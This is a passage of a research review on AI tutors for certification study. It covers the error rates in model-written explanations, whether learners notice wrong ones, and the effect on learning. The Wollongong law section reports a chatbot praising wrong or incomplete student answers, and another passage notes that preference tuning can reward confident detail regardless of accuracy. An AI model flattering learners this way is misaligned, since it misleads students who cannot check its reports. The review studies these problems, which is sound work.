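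In the second test, the models wrote their own reasoning for problems from four datasets, and automatic measures scored it. CosmosQA was the only dataset on which all four models scored higher when given the correct answer. Its scoring compared the reasoning with a text that contained the correct option, so a model could raise its score by repeating that option. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four models scored slightly lower when given the answer.

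Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws lie in how models structure their reasoning, not in uncertainty about the answer, but this goes further than the evidence. The second test relies largely on similarity scores, which can miss a false statement. Neither test has separate results for the problems a model would otherwise have answered wrongly, where the answer key should help most. Still, the pilot gives little reason to expect that giving a model only the correct answer will fix its explanation.

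Giving the tutor the answer key also makes errors in the key harder to notice. McGee and colleagues found the two wrong answers in the Arkansas statistics key because the models disagreed with it. A tutor that is given a wrong answer may argue for it instead. An app can still check for such errors by having the model answer each item once without the key and sending any disagreement to an editor.

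### The Munich statistics exam

The most detailed count of the remaining errors comes from *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), which studied a mock exam in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich. Seventy students took the exam on an online platform in January 2024. For each of the 38 tasks, the platform sent the model the question, the instructor's solution, the marking guidelines and the student's answer. The model wrote 2,389 pieces of feedback. It was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably make fewer errors.

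A researcher who also grades the course's real exam read every piece, and a second researcher checked the ones the first had flagged. They found that 167 pieces (6.99%) contained at least one error. They counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, including single mistranslated words, which raises the figure, but the second researcher did not look for errors the first had missed.

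About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty (137 pieces), compared with 2.6% of the feedback on right answers (30 pieces). Even when the model is given the solution, it still has to work out what the student did wrong.

Several errors came from misreading the task or applying the solution too literally:

- In 34 pieces, the model took quartiles from an earlier table instead of the new one.
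- In 30 pieces, it treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children.
- In 14 pieces, it showed the solution's formula for chi-squared, a measure of association, but explained a different method of calculating it.
- In 10 pieces, it rejected the correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the solution said "30 cents".

Herklotz and colleagues separate errors that students can easily spot from convincing ones that they probably can't. Most students would see that 0.30 euros and 30 cents are the same amount, though having a correct answer rejected is frustrating and could mislead someone who was already unsure. A fluent but false account of a concept is harder to spot. In eight pieces, the model confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not. A beginner who believed this could choose the wrong statistical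 measure in later questions.

The researchers did not count the errors in each group or test which ones students noticed. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback useful, but that rating does not show that they had checked it.

Models can do better at explaining wrong answers. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), immunology and physiology faculty rated 48 of a model's accounts of the misconceptions behind students' wrong answers, marking 45 "Excellent" and none "Poor". However, an explanation must also correct the misconception, not only identify a plausible one.

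### How many faulty explanations does one student meet?

An error rate of 7% sounds low until it is applied to a whole exam. The Munich students received about 34 pieces of feedback each (2,389 / 70), so the expected number of faulty pieces was

34 × 0.07 ≈ 2.4

If errors were independent, the chance of receiving at least one would be

1 − 0.93³⁴ ≈ 92%

However, the errors were clustered rather than independent. Thirteen tasks had none, while two had at least 30 each. Such clustering makes a student more likely to see an error, because nearly everyone attempts the error-prone tasks. If all 70 students received feedback on those two tasks, each had about a 71% chance of seeing an error on them alone.

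The risk is also higher for weaker students. At the Munich rates, a student who answers 25 of 34 tasks correctly can expect 1.6 faulty pieces of feedback and has an 82% chance of at least one. For a student who answers only nine correctly, the figures are 3.0 and 96%. Weaker students are probably also less able to recognise faulty feedback.

Errors are easier to find when they cluster. An instructor who read five pieces of feedback on each task, 190 in all, would have had about a 95% chance of seeing each of the two most common errors. Correcting those two would have removed 64 of the 167 faulty pieces.

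A certification candidate may work through far more questions than a statistics class covers. In 1,000 explanations, a 7% error rate would produce 70 faulty ones, and a 1% rate would produce 10. A rate of 0.1%, the factual error rate in a trial of Google's LearnLM tutor under human supervision, would produce one.

### Conversations about law

The Munich platform responded to finished answers, but a tutor often has to guide a student through several attempts. In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, Alimardani and Jane (2025) describe a chatbot they built to do this and tested in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia in late 2023. It used the same version of GPT-4 as the Munich platform. Its hidden prompt contained the questions, the educators' answer guides, and instructions to ask guiding questions without giving away the answers.

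| Test | Type of question | Conversations | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short problem scenario | 39 | 17 (43.6%) |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 23 (53.5%) |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 15 (39.5%) |
| 4 | Short answers with some analysis | 26 | 7 (26.9%) |
| 5 | Answers of a few words | 32 | 2 (6.3%) |

Errors therefore occurred in 40% to 54% of conversations about problem scenarios and in 6% to 27% of conversations with short-answer questions. These are shares of conversations, so they are not directly comparable with the 7% of individual pieces in Munich. If each conversation contained eight replies and errors were independent, 40% to 54% would mean that 6% to 9% of replies were faulty, so the two studies' error rates may be closer than they look.

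Invented facts were rarer than Alimardani and Jane had expected, probably because the prompt supplied the content. A more persistent problem was that the chatbot praised wrong or incomplete answers. Alimardani and Jane counted this as an error even when the chatbot then gave the correct answer, since a student might stop reading after the praise. When the chatbot asked about the sentence reduction for a guilty plea, one student replied "yay", apparently to earlier praise, and the chatbot called the answer absolutely correct.

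Both errors in the fifth test occurred when a student answered "rehabilitation" and then just "deterrence". The answer guide required "rehabilitation" and "specific deterrence", but the chatbot accepted the less specific answer. When other students gave "deterrence" first, the chatbot corrected them or asked them to try again. The educators had tested many possible replies before the class, but not "deterrence" after "rehabilitation".

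An answer guide can also leave out something that a student brings up. The Wollongong guide did not say that the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise comes from case law. When a student wrongly named the Crimes Act as the doctrine's source, the chatbot called this a good start.

To test newer models, Alimardani and Jane replayed five conversations that had gone badly. They had six later models, the newest from February 2025, each write the next reply three times. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored about two points higher than the original model on average, but o1-mini scored 0.7 lower, and the researchers emphasise that newer models are not always better. A two-point gain is substantial, but five conversations chosen for their problems cannot show how often a newer model would fail overall.

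### Logic hints without enough reasons

In a logic proof, everyone knows the conclusion from the start, and the student has to find the steps. *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) used such proofs to test hints from DeepSeek-V3, without a separate reasoning mode. The model suggested and explained the next step in each of 1,050 partly finished proofs from the homework of 30 students.

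A program that checks logical rules found 75% of the hints correct. It marked a hint wrong if the step was invalid, repeated one the student had already taken, or relied on statements the student had not yet derived. Accuracy fell from 87.9% at the easiest of five levels to 63.2% at the hardest, so knowing the correct answer helped less as the number of possible ways to reach it grew.

Two experts then rated about a fifth of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 4.

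| Criterion | What the experts looked for | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The hint follows the rules and fits the student's progress | 3.90 |
| Clarity | The wording is clear and free of irrelevant detail | 3.09 |
| Justification | The explanation gives a reason for the step | 2.24 |
| Subgoaling | The explanation shows how the step helps with the rest of the proof | 1.66 |

The same distinctions apply to the bond item. "Discount the second coupon" is a clear and consistent hint. A justification would add that money received later is worth less today, and subgoaling would add that the price is the sum of all three discounted payments. Without these additions, a student can follow the instruction but may not know how to price the next bond.

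An LLM judge's ratings correlated moderately with the experts' on the first three criteria but hardly at all on subgoaling, where its mean rating of 2.47 was too high. Tithi and colleagues recommend testing each hint with a symbolic checker, a program that applies formal rules, before a student sees it. Calculation items allow similar checks, but a program can't verify a judgment about professional ethics in the same way. Even in logic, the checker would catch invalid steps but not weak justifications.

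### Retrieval from approved course material

An answer key can't cover every follow-up question, so a tutor can instead use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A program splits approved textbooks, slides or standards into short passages and stores a vector for each. When a student asks a question, the program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from them, often with citations.

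*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a tutor of this kind for six courses at the University of Lethbridge in Canada. Each course has its own collection, so the tutor does not answer from another instructor's material. Staff can update a collection without retraining the model, and students can open the cited passages. A certification provider could use the same method to supply the current edition of a standard or the law in force on the exam date.

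The search can fail first. A student who has just read about net present value might ask, "Can you show me that with numbers?", which does not name the topic. In five of the courses, CourseChat's original method kept the intended topic in 23% to 40% of follow-up questions. A program that worked out the topic from the recent conversation raised this to between 90% and 100% with the same language model.

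The model can also misstate a passage that the search has correctly found. Shapiro and Lindemann tested a larger candidate model on 12 cases with fixed passages. It had to quote its sources exactly, and a program checked the quotations. Nine answers passed the program's checks, but one of them contained a materially wrong claim. The candidate did better than the existing system in five cases and worse in three. In one new error, it presented a qualified benefit of holding cash as a guarantee. Shapiro and Lindemann kept the existing model.

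Misstated passages may be a bigger problem than missing ones, at least for small models. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted 100 failed answers from two such models:

- 53% got exact details wrong, such as commands, field names or version numbers.
- 24% were incomplete.
- 19% lacked the relevant passage.
- 4% added unsupported claims.

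These are shares of the failures, not of all answers. The failures matter for information technology exams, where a question may depend on one command or setting.

Good systems can still be accurate. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) tested a tutor on 91 questions that students had posted in a programming course, and about 94% of its answers were correct. All 14 answers to conceptual questions were correct. The search had found a helpful passage for only ten of them, so the model could evidently answer the other four without one. The tutor did worst on course logistics, with 17 of 21 correct, probably because a model can't give a course's deadlines and rules unless someone supplies them.

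In the same study, when the search included old quizzes and exams, they took up an average of 7.5 of the top ten results for conceptual questions and crowded out the lectures that explained the concepts. The developers therefore searched the quizzes and exams separately. A certification tutor would probably also need to search its question bank separately from its textbooks.

Results vary widely between systems. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) cites a medical system based on GPT-4 with 96.4% accuracy and no observed hallucinations, but it also cites reviews that found the benefit of retrieved passages depends on their relevance, the task and the evaluation method. Evaluation can be circular, as in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), which had no human-written references for its tutor and so used the tutor's own answer as the reference in two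 of its four measures. The study acknowledges that those two measures check only whether the answer and the retrieved passages are consistent with each other.

### A Security+ course with two kinds of questions

*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (Iyer, 2026) describes a course at Grambling State University in Louisiana in which a tutor moved beyond an existing answer key. The course prepared students for Security+, an entry-level cybersecurity certification from the industry association CompTIA. In spring 2026, students used a web application with 214 human-written questions and answers. Of these, 88 imitated the exam's performance-based tasks, such as matching and drag-and-drop exercises.

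The application also has a practice mode in which Llama 3, an open model from 2024, writes new multiple-choice questions. A student chooses a lesson and one of three levels (recall, apply or analyze), answers the question, and immediately receives feedback and an explanation. Students who have used up the fixed set of questions therefore have a practically unlimited supply of new ones.

Human-written questions protect students from the model's mistakes much better than generated ones, because the tutor can be given an answer that does not depend on the model. When the model generates a question, it also writes the answer key and the explanation. If it misunderstands a security protocol, all three can contain the same mistake, and a student who checks the explanation against the key will find that they agree.

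Staff only spot-checked the generated questions, and Iyer reports neither an error rate nor any measure of learning. Students submitted a screenshot of the generated quiz for a grade, although it had been checked less thoroughly than the human-written material, which they used with answer keys to test themselves.

Retrieved passages would give the generated questions a better basis only if the model can use them. In a separate experiment, Iyer trained a 0.9-billion-parameter model, far smaller than any commercial tutor, on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. When the prompt contained the correct entry for a technique absent from this training, the model used the entry properly in at most two of 50 answers. Most of the others followed the format of security advisories from its training data.

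CourseChat uses 435 quiz questions with stored answers, hints and explanations instead of generating questions during a session. An instructor can therefore check each explanation once, before any student reads it. When Shapiro and Lindemann described the system in October 2026, the instructors had not yet done so.

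## Do students notice wrong explanations, and what happens when they do not?

Until an instructor reads a tutor's explanations, the student is the only person who can catch a wrong one. Researchers call accepting a model's wrong output *over-reliance*. The harm depends on how often students miss errors and whether they later lose marks because of them.

### Why beginners are badly placed to check

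Checking an explanation takes much of the knowledge the explanation is supposed to teach. The bond solution that leaves out the second coupon still leads to the right option. A candidate who can already price bonds will see that a three-year bond needs three payments in the sum, but one who is still learning the method will see only a formula, some arithmetic and the right letter, with no grounds for objecting. Errors such as the Munich tutor's failure to accept 0.3021 euros as 30 cents are easier to spot because noticing them takes no knowledge of the subject.

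Beginners who can't check an explanation's content tend to judge it by how fluent, detailed and confident it sounds. These qualities are a poor guide, because models write their errors in the same style as their correct statements. *ChatGPT as economics tutor* compared three OpenAI models on explaining 56 economic concepts and answering 25 multiple-choice questions. The newer models were very accurate, but they stated their remaining errors with complete confidence, which makes the errors hard for students to recognise. The study graded the models' text and did not test any students.

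Training may add to the problem. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that developers tune models on human preferences, and that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model can therefore learn to supply detail whether or not the detail is right.

A tutor can mislead students even when it is visibly failing. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot tried several times to correct faulty code, then replied that the code had no fault and the exercise therefore had no solution. The student closed the session. A certification candidate with an answer key would at least know that a solution exists.

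### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether students notice errors. The team built a chatbot for introductory statistics, placed it in a learning environment like an online course, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying.

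The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems, consulted the chatbot when they wanted, and could use an online textbook and search engines to check its replies. Every reply had a button for reporting problems. The researchers told participants to use it and offered a small bonus to encourage them.

According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the institute's own account of the study, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also reduced participants' confidence in their own ability.

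Some participants may have had doubts without pressing the button to report an error. But if most of them had noticed the errors, their accuracy would not have fallen by more than half.

Accuracy fell more among participants who knew less about statistics. Many participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already believed, which fails when someone has no belief on the matter or a false one. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, while accuracy fell more among women than men. Li suggests keeping such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept, and perhaps using them once students know the basics and are preparing for a test.

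The fall of about 35 percentage points measures the damage where an error occurs, because the planted errors concerned the very topics that the problems tested. A real tutor makes fewer. If faulty explanations affected 7% of a student's problems, and each did the same damage as in the experiment, average accuracy would fall by

0.07 × 35 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

At a 1% error rate, the fall would be about a third of a point. Even with average falls this small, students could seriously misunderstand particular topics. A candidate who reads 1,000 explanations at that error rate would see ten faulty ones and, at the Stevens rate, leave eight or nine of them unreported.

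The experiment also has two weaknesses. It measured participants' accuracy on practice problems while the chatbot was still available, not what they remembered on a later exam. The design was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign participants to groups fully at random and had to adjust statistically for differences between the groups.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

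A candidate with an answer key is most vulnerable when the tutor's answer is right and only its explanation is wrong. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) isolated this case by asking people to tell apart Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings, a task few people know well. They recruited 186 adults online and, after exclusions, analysed the results of 160, with 40 in each of four randomly assigned groups. One group worked without help. The other three saw GPT-4o's classification of each building, which was always correct, with either no explanation, a correct explanation or a wrong one.

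Participants first classified six buildings alone, then twelve with the support their group received, and then six more alone. The wrong explanations were at most three sentences long. They mentioned features that were visible in the picture but belonged to another style, so looking at the building again would not expose the mistake. But participants could click a button to read an accurate description of each style.

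Wrong explanations left participants worse at classifying buildings after the support ended. They also impaired participants' reasoning, which the researchers measured by asking them to describe and explain each style in their own words. A language model graded these descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human coders.

People who saw wrong explanations also did worse while the support was still available, even though they could have scored perfectly by copying the classification every time. Some must have rejected correct advice, perhaps because the explanation did not seem to fit it.

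This is the best available evidence that a wrong explanation can harm a student even when the answer is right. It is weaker evidence of how large the harm is, because the explanations were wrong for all twelve buildings. A tutor whose explanations are usually sound would also give many correct descriptions of the same concept, which might outweigh a single false one.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

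An explanation could help a student by exposing the weak point in a wrong answer. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and replies from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether the reply included clickable sources. Each participant saw every variation.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They also made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. The drop in follow-up questions is a problem for tutoring, because asking them is one of the few ways a student can uncover a mistake.

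Sources were a better safeguard than explanations. They increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This supports letting students open the passage a tutor cites, as CourseChat does at the University of Lethbridge. Students still have to read the passage and notice if the tutor's account differs from it.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. This result is based on only three contradictory explanations, out of 12 for wrong answers. Looking for contradictions also would not expose an explanation that reasons consistently from a false premise.

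A student can sometimes expose a contradiction in a tutor's explanation by asking for a worked example. Suppose a tutor wrongly states that a bond trades above its face value when its yield exceeds its coupon. A beginner would see nothing wrong with that statement. But if the student asks for an example and the tutor correctly calculates a price of 97.33 for a bond with a face value of 100, the price contradicts the rule, and the student has a reason to check the textbook.

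### Shorter replies, expressed uncertainty and warnings

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up the statistics experiment in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* by changing how the chatbot wrote. One version gave shorter replies, which helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, plausibly because a gap between two steps is easier to see with less text around it. However, shorter replies did not lead learners to consult other resources more often, and learners still need other resources to check the facts in a short reply.

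Another version of the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect responses, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the material.

A tutor that expresses doubt about every explanation does little to help students find the faulty ones. Suppose it writes 100 explanations and seven are faulty. If it adds "I may be wrong" to all 100, 7% of the marked explanations are faulty, and students can't tell which ones to distrust. If it adds the phrase to only five of the faulty explanations and ten of the sound ones, a third of the marked explanations are faulty (5 of 15), compared with about 2% of the rest (2 of 85), so students know which ones to check most carefully.

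Producing such a selective signal is difficult, because a model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether its explanation is sound.

Many products instead display a general notice that the model can make mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief) tested such a notice with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo practising systems of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave the hints. One group read that Maddox "can make mistakes" and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other group was told only to read his messages carefully.

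Students who had seen the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for those who had not. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. The researchers suggest that the warning may have made students more reflective. But the hints came from the same fox that the warning had told students to doubt, so they may instead have relied on it more.

The study can't show whether a warning helps students catch errors, because Maddox made no errors. The researchers had written all the hints in advance. They also didn't report what the students learned, because class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test.

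Ignorance of the risk may not be the main reason students fail to check a model's answers. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, a study from the University of Chicago and the University of Washington, Li, Liu and colleagues gave high-school students a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on why models invent facts and how to check them. All 19 participants had said beforehand that they knew models could be inaccurate. After the lesson, they took many more precautions when answering questions about current events, but their behaviour hardly changed when they looked for sources to support an argument. Since a whole lesson had such uneven effects, a disclaimer under the chat box is unlikely to make candidates check answers consistently.

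### Fallible tutors that still helped

Not every study of flawed tutors found harm. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, told physics students that their AI "peer" could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly, and the students still learned from it. The trial took place in lab sessions of an introductory university course, and 141 of the 165 students passed the checks for attention and effort.

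Students first took a 30-question test of Newtonian mechanics. The website then showed them each question they got wrong and asked them to explain their reasoning. In the treatment group, GPT-4o received this reasoning and discussed the misconception with the student for three turns. Students in the control group discussed a historical figure in physics with the model. Everyone then took a second test on the same concepts.

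| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their mistakes with the AI peer | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed physics history | 51.5% | 62.7% |

The treatment group finished 10.5 percentage points ahead, which shows that discussing one's mistakes with a fallible model can be much better than not discussing them. Whether the model's errors did any harm is unknown, because no group had an accurate tutor. It is also unknown whether the frank description helped, because no group discussed its mistakes with the same model under a more flattering description.

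The 40% comes from GPT-4o's own attempt at the first test, where it got 59% right when given written descriptions of the pictures. It is not the share of GPT-4o's explanations that were wrong. Many of the model's failures involved pictures, and a model that misreads a diagram may still explain Newton's third law correctly. Weijers and colleagues compared the students' improvement with experts' annotations of the dialogues and found what they call initial evidence that the improvement did not depend on the model's correctness.

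In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) assigned 252 learners working on 12 mathematics problems to receive feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive no feedback. Learners whose feedback was never wrong gained more than those who received none. Surprisingly, so did learners whose feedback was always wrong.

Learners who received only wrong feedback were more confused than the no-feedback group and spent longer on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how much anyone learned.

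The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. This may be chance, or students may find wrong feedback harder to detect when it is mixed with correct feedback. A certification tutor is wrong far less often, so its students have even less reason to become suspicious. The result for the group whose feedback was always wrong therefore gives little reassurance about real tutors.

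What students learn from a wrong explanation also depends on the kind of error. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had people practise school mathematics with different kinds of help and then tested them without any. Wrong explanations, which contained arithmetic errors and incorrect final answers, produced smaller gains than correct ones but larger gains than seeing only the correct answer. An explanation with an arithmetic error can still teach the right method. In the bond item, a student can still learn to discount three payments from a solution that gives 97.83 instead of 97.33, but learns to discount only two when copying a solution that leaves out a coupon.

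### When people do overrule the model

In some settings, explanations help people reject wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's predicted answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six predictions were right and four were wrong. Three of the four groups also saw additional information.

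| Support | Agreed with a right prediction | Corrected a wrong prediction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Participants who read the model's explanations did best on every measure and were the only group to beat the model's own 60% accuracy, but they still left more than half of its wrong predictions uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, who faced 80 wrong predictions between them, so the figures in the table correspond to 38 corrections with the explanation and 22 without. The paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error, so it is uncertain whether the difference in corrections is statistically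 significant. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many of these questions people would have answered correctly alone.

The advantage disappeared on visual puzzles, where participants had to infer a missing panel in a pattern. People who read a model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any form of support, though the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate test with 27 people, seeing the model's prediction raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made people more confident.

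A likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can compare each step with the text and see where the argument fails. Comparing a verbal account with an abstract pattern takes more work. This fits earlier research cited by Spitzer and colleagues, which suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to verify.

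Engineering students did even better in a small study. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked 38 of them to judge four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics questions, two right and two wrong. All had taken or were taking a relevant course. They accepted a wrong solution in only 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) but rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). More frequent AI users made more mistakes overall.

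Such scepticism would lead students to reject many sound explanations from a good tutor. If seven of 100 explanations were faulty, students with these rates would reject six or seven faulty explanations and about 20 sound ones, so three-quarters of those they rejected would be correct. In practice they would probably be less suspicious, because the survey asked them to look for mistakes and half of its solutions were wrong. The wrong solutions also chose the wrong option, so students could detect them by solving the problem, but this would not reveal a bad explanation for the right option.

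### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

In the cases that went well, students usually had a way to check the tutor independently and a reason to do so. The physics students knew their first answer was wrong and had already completed half a semester of teaching. The LSAT participants had the question text in front of them. The engineers had taken relevant coursework and had clear instructions to judge each solution. Learners whose mathematics feedback was always wrong had repeated signs of a problem.

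Having a reliable reference nearby was not enough for people to catch errors. The statistics learners had a textbook and the internet, and the architecture participants could read an accurate description with one click. Both groups had another task to finish and little reason to stop and check a plausible reply. A tutor can prompt students to check by marking specific doubtful statements, or by asking them to solve the problem before showing an explanation, so that they have their own answer to compare with the tutor's.

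The studies also measured different outcomes, such as correcting a wrong prediction, solving a practice problem with the chatbot open, and passing a test without it. The LSAT results cover participants' decisions but not what they would remember. Only some of the studies tested people afterwards without the tutor, and they did so soon after practice, whereas a candidate may sit the exam months later.

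### How far this applies to certification candidates

The statistics experiment probably applies best to candidates who are new to a field. Its participants included adult learners, and its subject resembles the quantitative material in finance exams. Candidates have a stronger motive to get things right than people working for a small bonus, but they may still lack the knowledge to do so. They also often have an answer key, which lets them catch wrong answers. When the answer is right, they are in the same position as the architecture participants.

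Experienced candidates should catch more wrong explanations. A nurse revising familiar procedures has more knowledge to check an explanation against than someone changing careers to enter cybersecurity. But the same nurse may be a beginner on a recent change in the law, so detection will vary by topic as well as by person. The Tokyo results apply least to certification students, since they come from 12- and 13-year-olds using a tutor whose hints were all correct.

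Wrong suggestions can still harm students who know the subject. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) gave master's students in Germany multiple-choice tests on material they had already covered. Some students saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations, several of which were wrong. The percentages below are shares of available marks on the first attempt.

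| Course | GPT-4o | Students without its output | Students with its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive visual data analysis | 90% | 79% | 85% |
| Computer vision | 84% | 91% | 86% |

In both courses, students who saw the output scored closer to GPT-4o than those who didn't. That helped where the model was better than the students and hurt where it was worse. The groups had only 9 to 16 members, and the differences were not significant on the researchers' preferred test, so this is a hint and no more. But the pattern is what one would expect if students follow a tutor on some questions regardless of whether it is right:

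score with the tutor = (1 − *f*) × own score + *f* × tutor's score

Here *f* is the share of questions on which the student adopts the tutor's answer. On exams where leading models score above 95%, few candidates would lose marks by adopting the tutor's answers. On the Fortinet product questions, where no tested model scored above 62.4%, a well-prepared candidate who adopted them could do worse than one who ignored the tutor.

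## Do students learn more with a model tutor?

A student can score higher with a tutor's help without learning anything. If a candidate pastes every practice item into a chatbot and copies its answers, their practice score rises to match the chatbot's, but they enter the exam knowing no more than before. *Practice performance* is how much a student gets right while the tutor is available, rather than on a later test without it.

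Researchers usually report the difference between groups on such a test in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. If the SD is 15 percentage points, a gain of 0.2 SD is three points, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. For comparison, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites reviews that put the average gain from human tutoring in schools at about 0.3 SD.

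### Explaining an error or helping the student correct it

In November 2026, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, reported an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University that compared explanations with guided questioning. The 400 participants were adults recruited online. All had failed to write an equation for a fence around three sides of a rectangular field. They then practised on three variations: a fence with a gate, one with internal dividers, and one made of two materials with different prices. After each attempt, they received one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random for each person:

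- *Correct answer*: whether their equation was right, and the correct equation
- *Generic explanation*: the same, plus a prepared explanation of the correct equation and a labelled diagram
- *Personalised explanation*: the same as the generic version, plus two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about the participant's own mistake
- *Guided questioning*: a chat in which Gemini had the correct equation but withheld it, asking questions that led the participant towards it

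In one problem, participants had 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate. A participant in the last group wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant replied 2*x* + 2*y* = 500 but then removed a whole side to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation to 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. Participants in the other groups saw that equation right after their first attempt.

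Everyone then took a test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, and one combined several features.

| Feedback | Score on harder versions | Score on combined question | Practice time | Helpfulness rating (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 46% | 6.8 min | 4.2 |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 41% | 6.8 min | 4.4 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 36% | 7.3 min | 4.8 |
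| Guided questioning | 54% | 42% | 13.3 min | 5.0 |

On the harder versions, the guided questioning group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups. The result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), though Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so they were not looking for one. The 6-point lead over the generic explanation group alone was too small to distinguish from chance with about 100 people in each group. Guided questioning had no detectable advantage on the combined question.

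It also took nearly twice as long. In the extra six minutes, the other participants could have attempted two or three more problems, and the experiment can't show whether that would have helped them as much. Guided participants didn't seem to mind the extra time, since they reported less frustration and more interest than those who read explanations.

Personalised explanations did no better than generic ones, and neither reliably beat showing the correct answer. The two explanation groups together scored 4 points higher than the correct-answer group on the harder versions. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between −5 and +13 points, so explanations may have helped somewhat. Participants thought they did. Those given personalised explanations rated their feedback as more helpful than those given generic ones did, but scored no higher, so students' ratings are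 a poor measure of how much a tutor teaches them.

### What this means for a tutor that mainly explains

Certification question banks usually already include a rationale for each item. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, adding a model's comments on the student's own mistake to this kind of rationale produced no measurable benefit. If the comments add little when they are right, even a small share of wrong ones could cancel the benefit.

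The result applies best to a tutor that automatically comments on every wrong answer. The experiment didn't test requests from candidates who have read the stored rationale and still don't understand one step. Its explanations also concerned short algebra problems, where a beginner can learn a lot by comparing two equations. A candidate learns much less from seeing that the answer to a professional ethics question is C.

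Kumar and colleagues, however, found that explanations helped more than the answer alone. Asher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more detailed feedback also usually helped more than the answer alone, and suggest that their own participants may have known too little to use the explanations.

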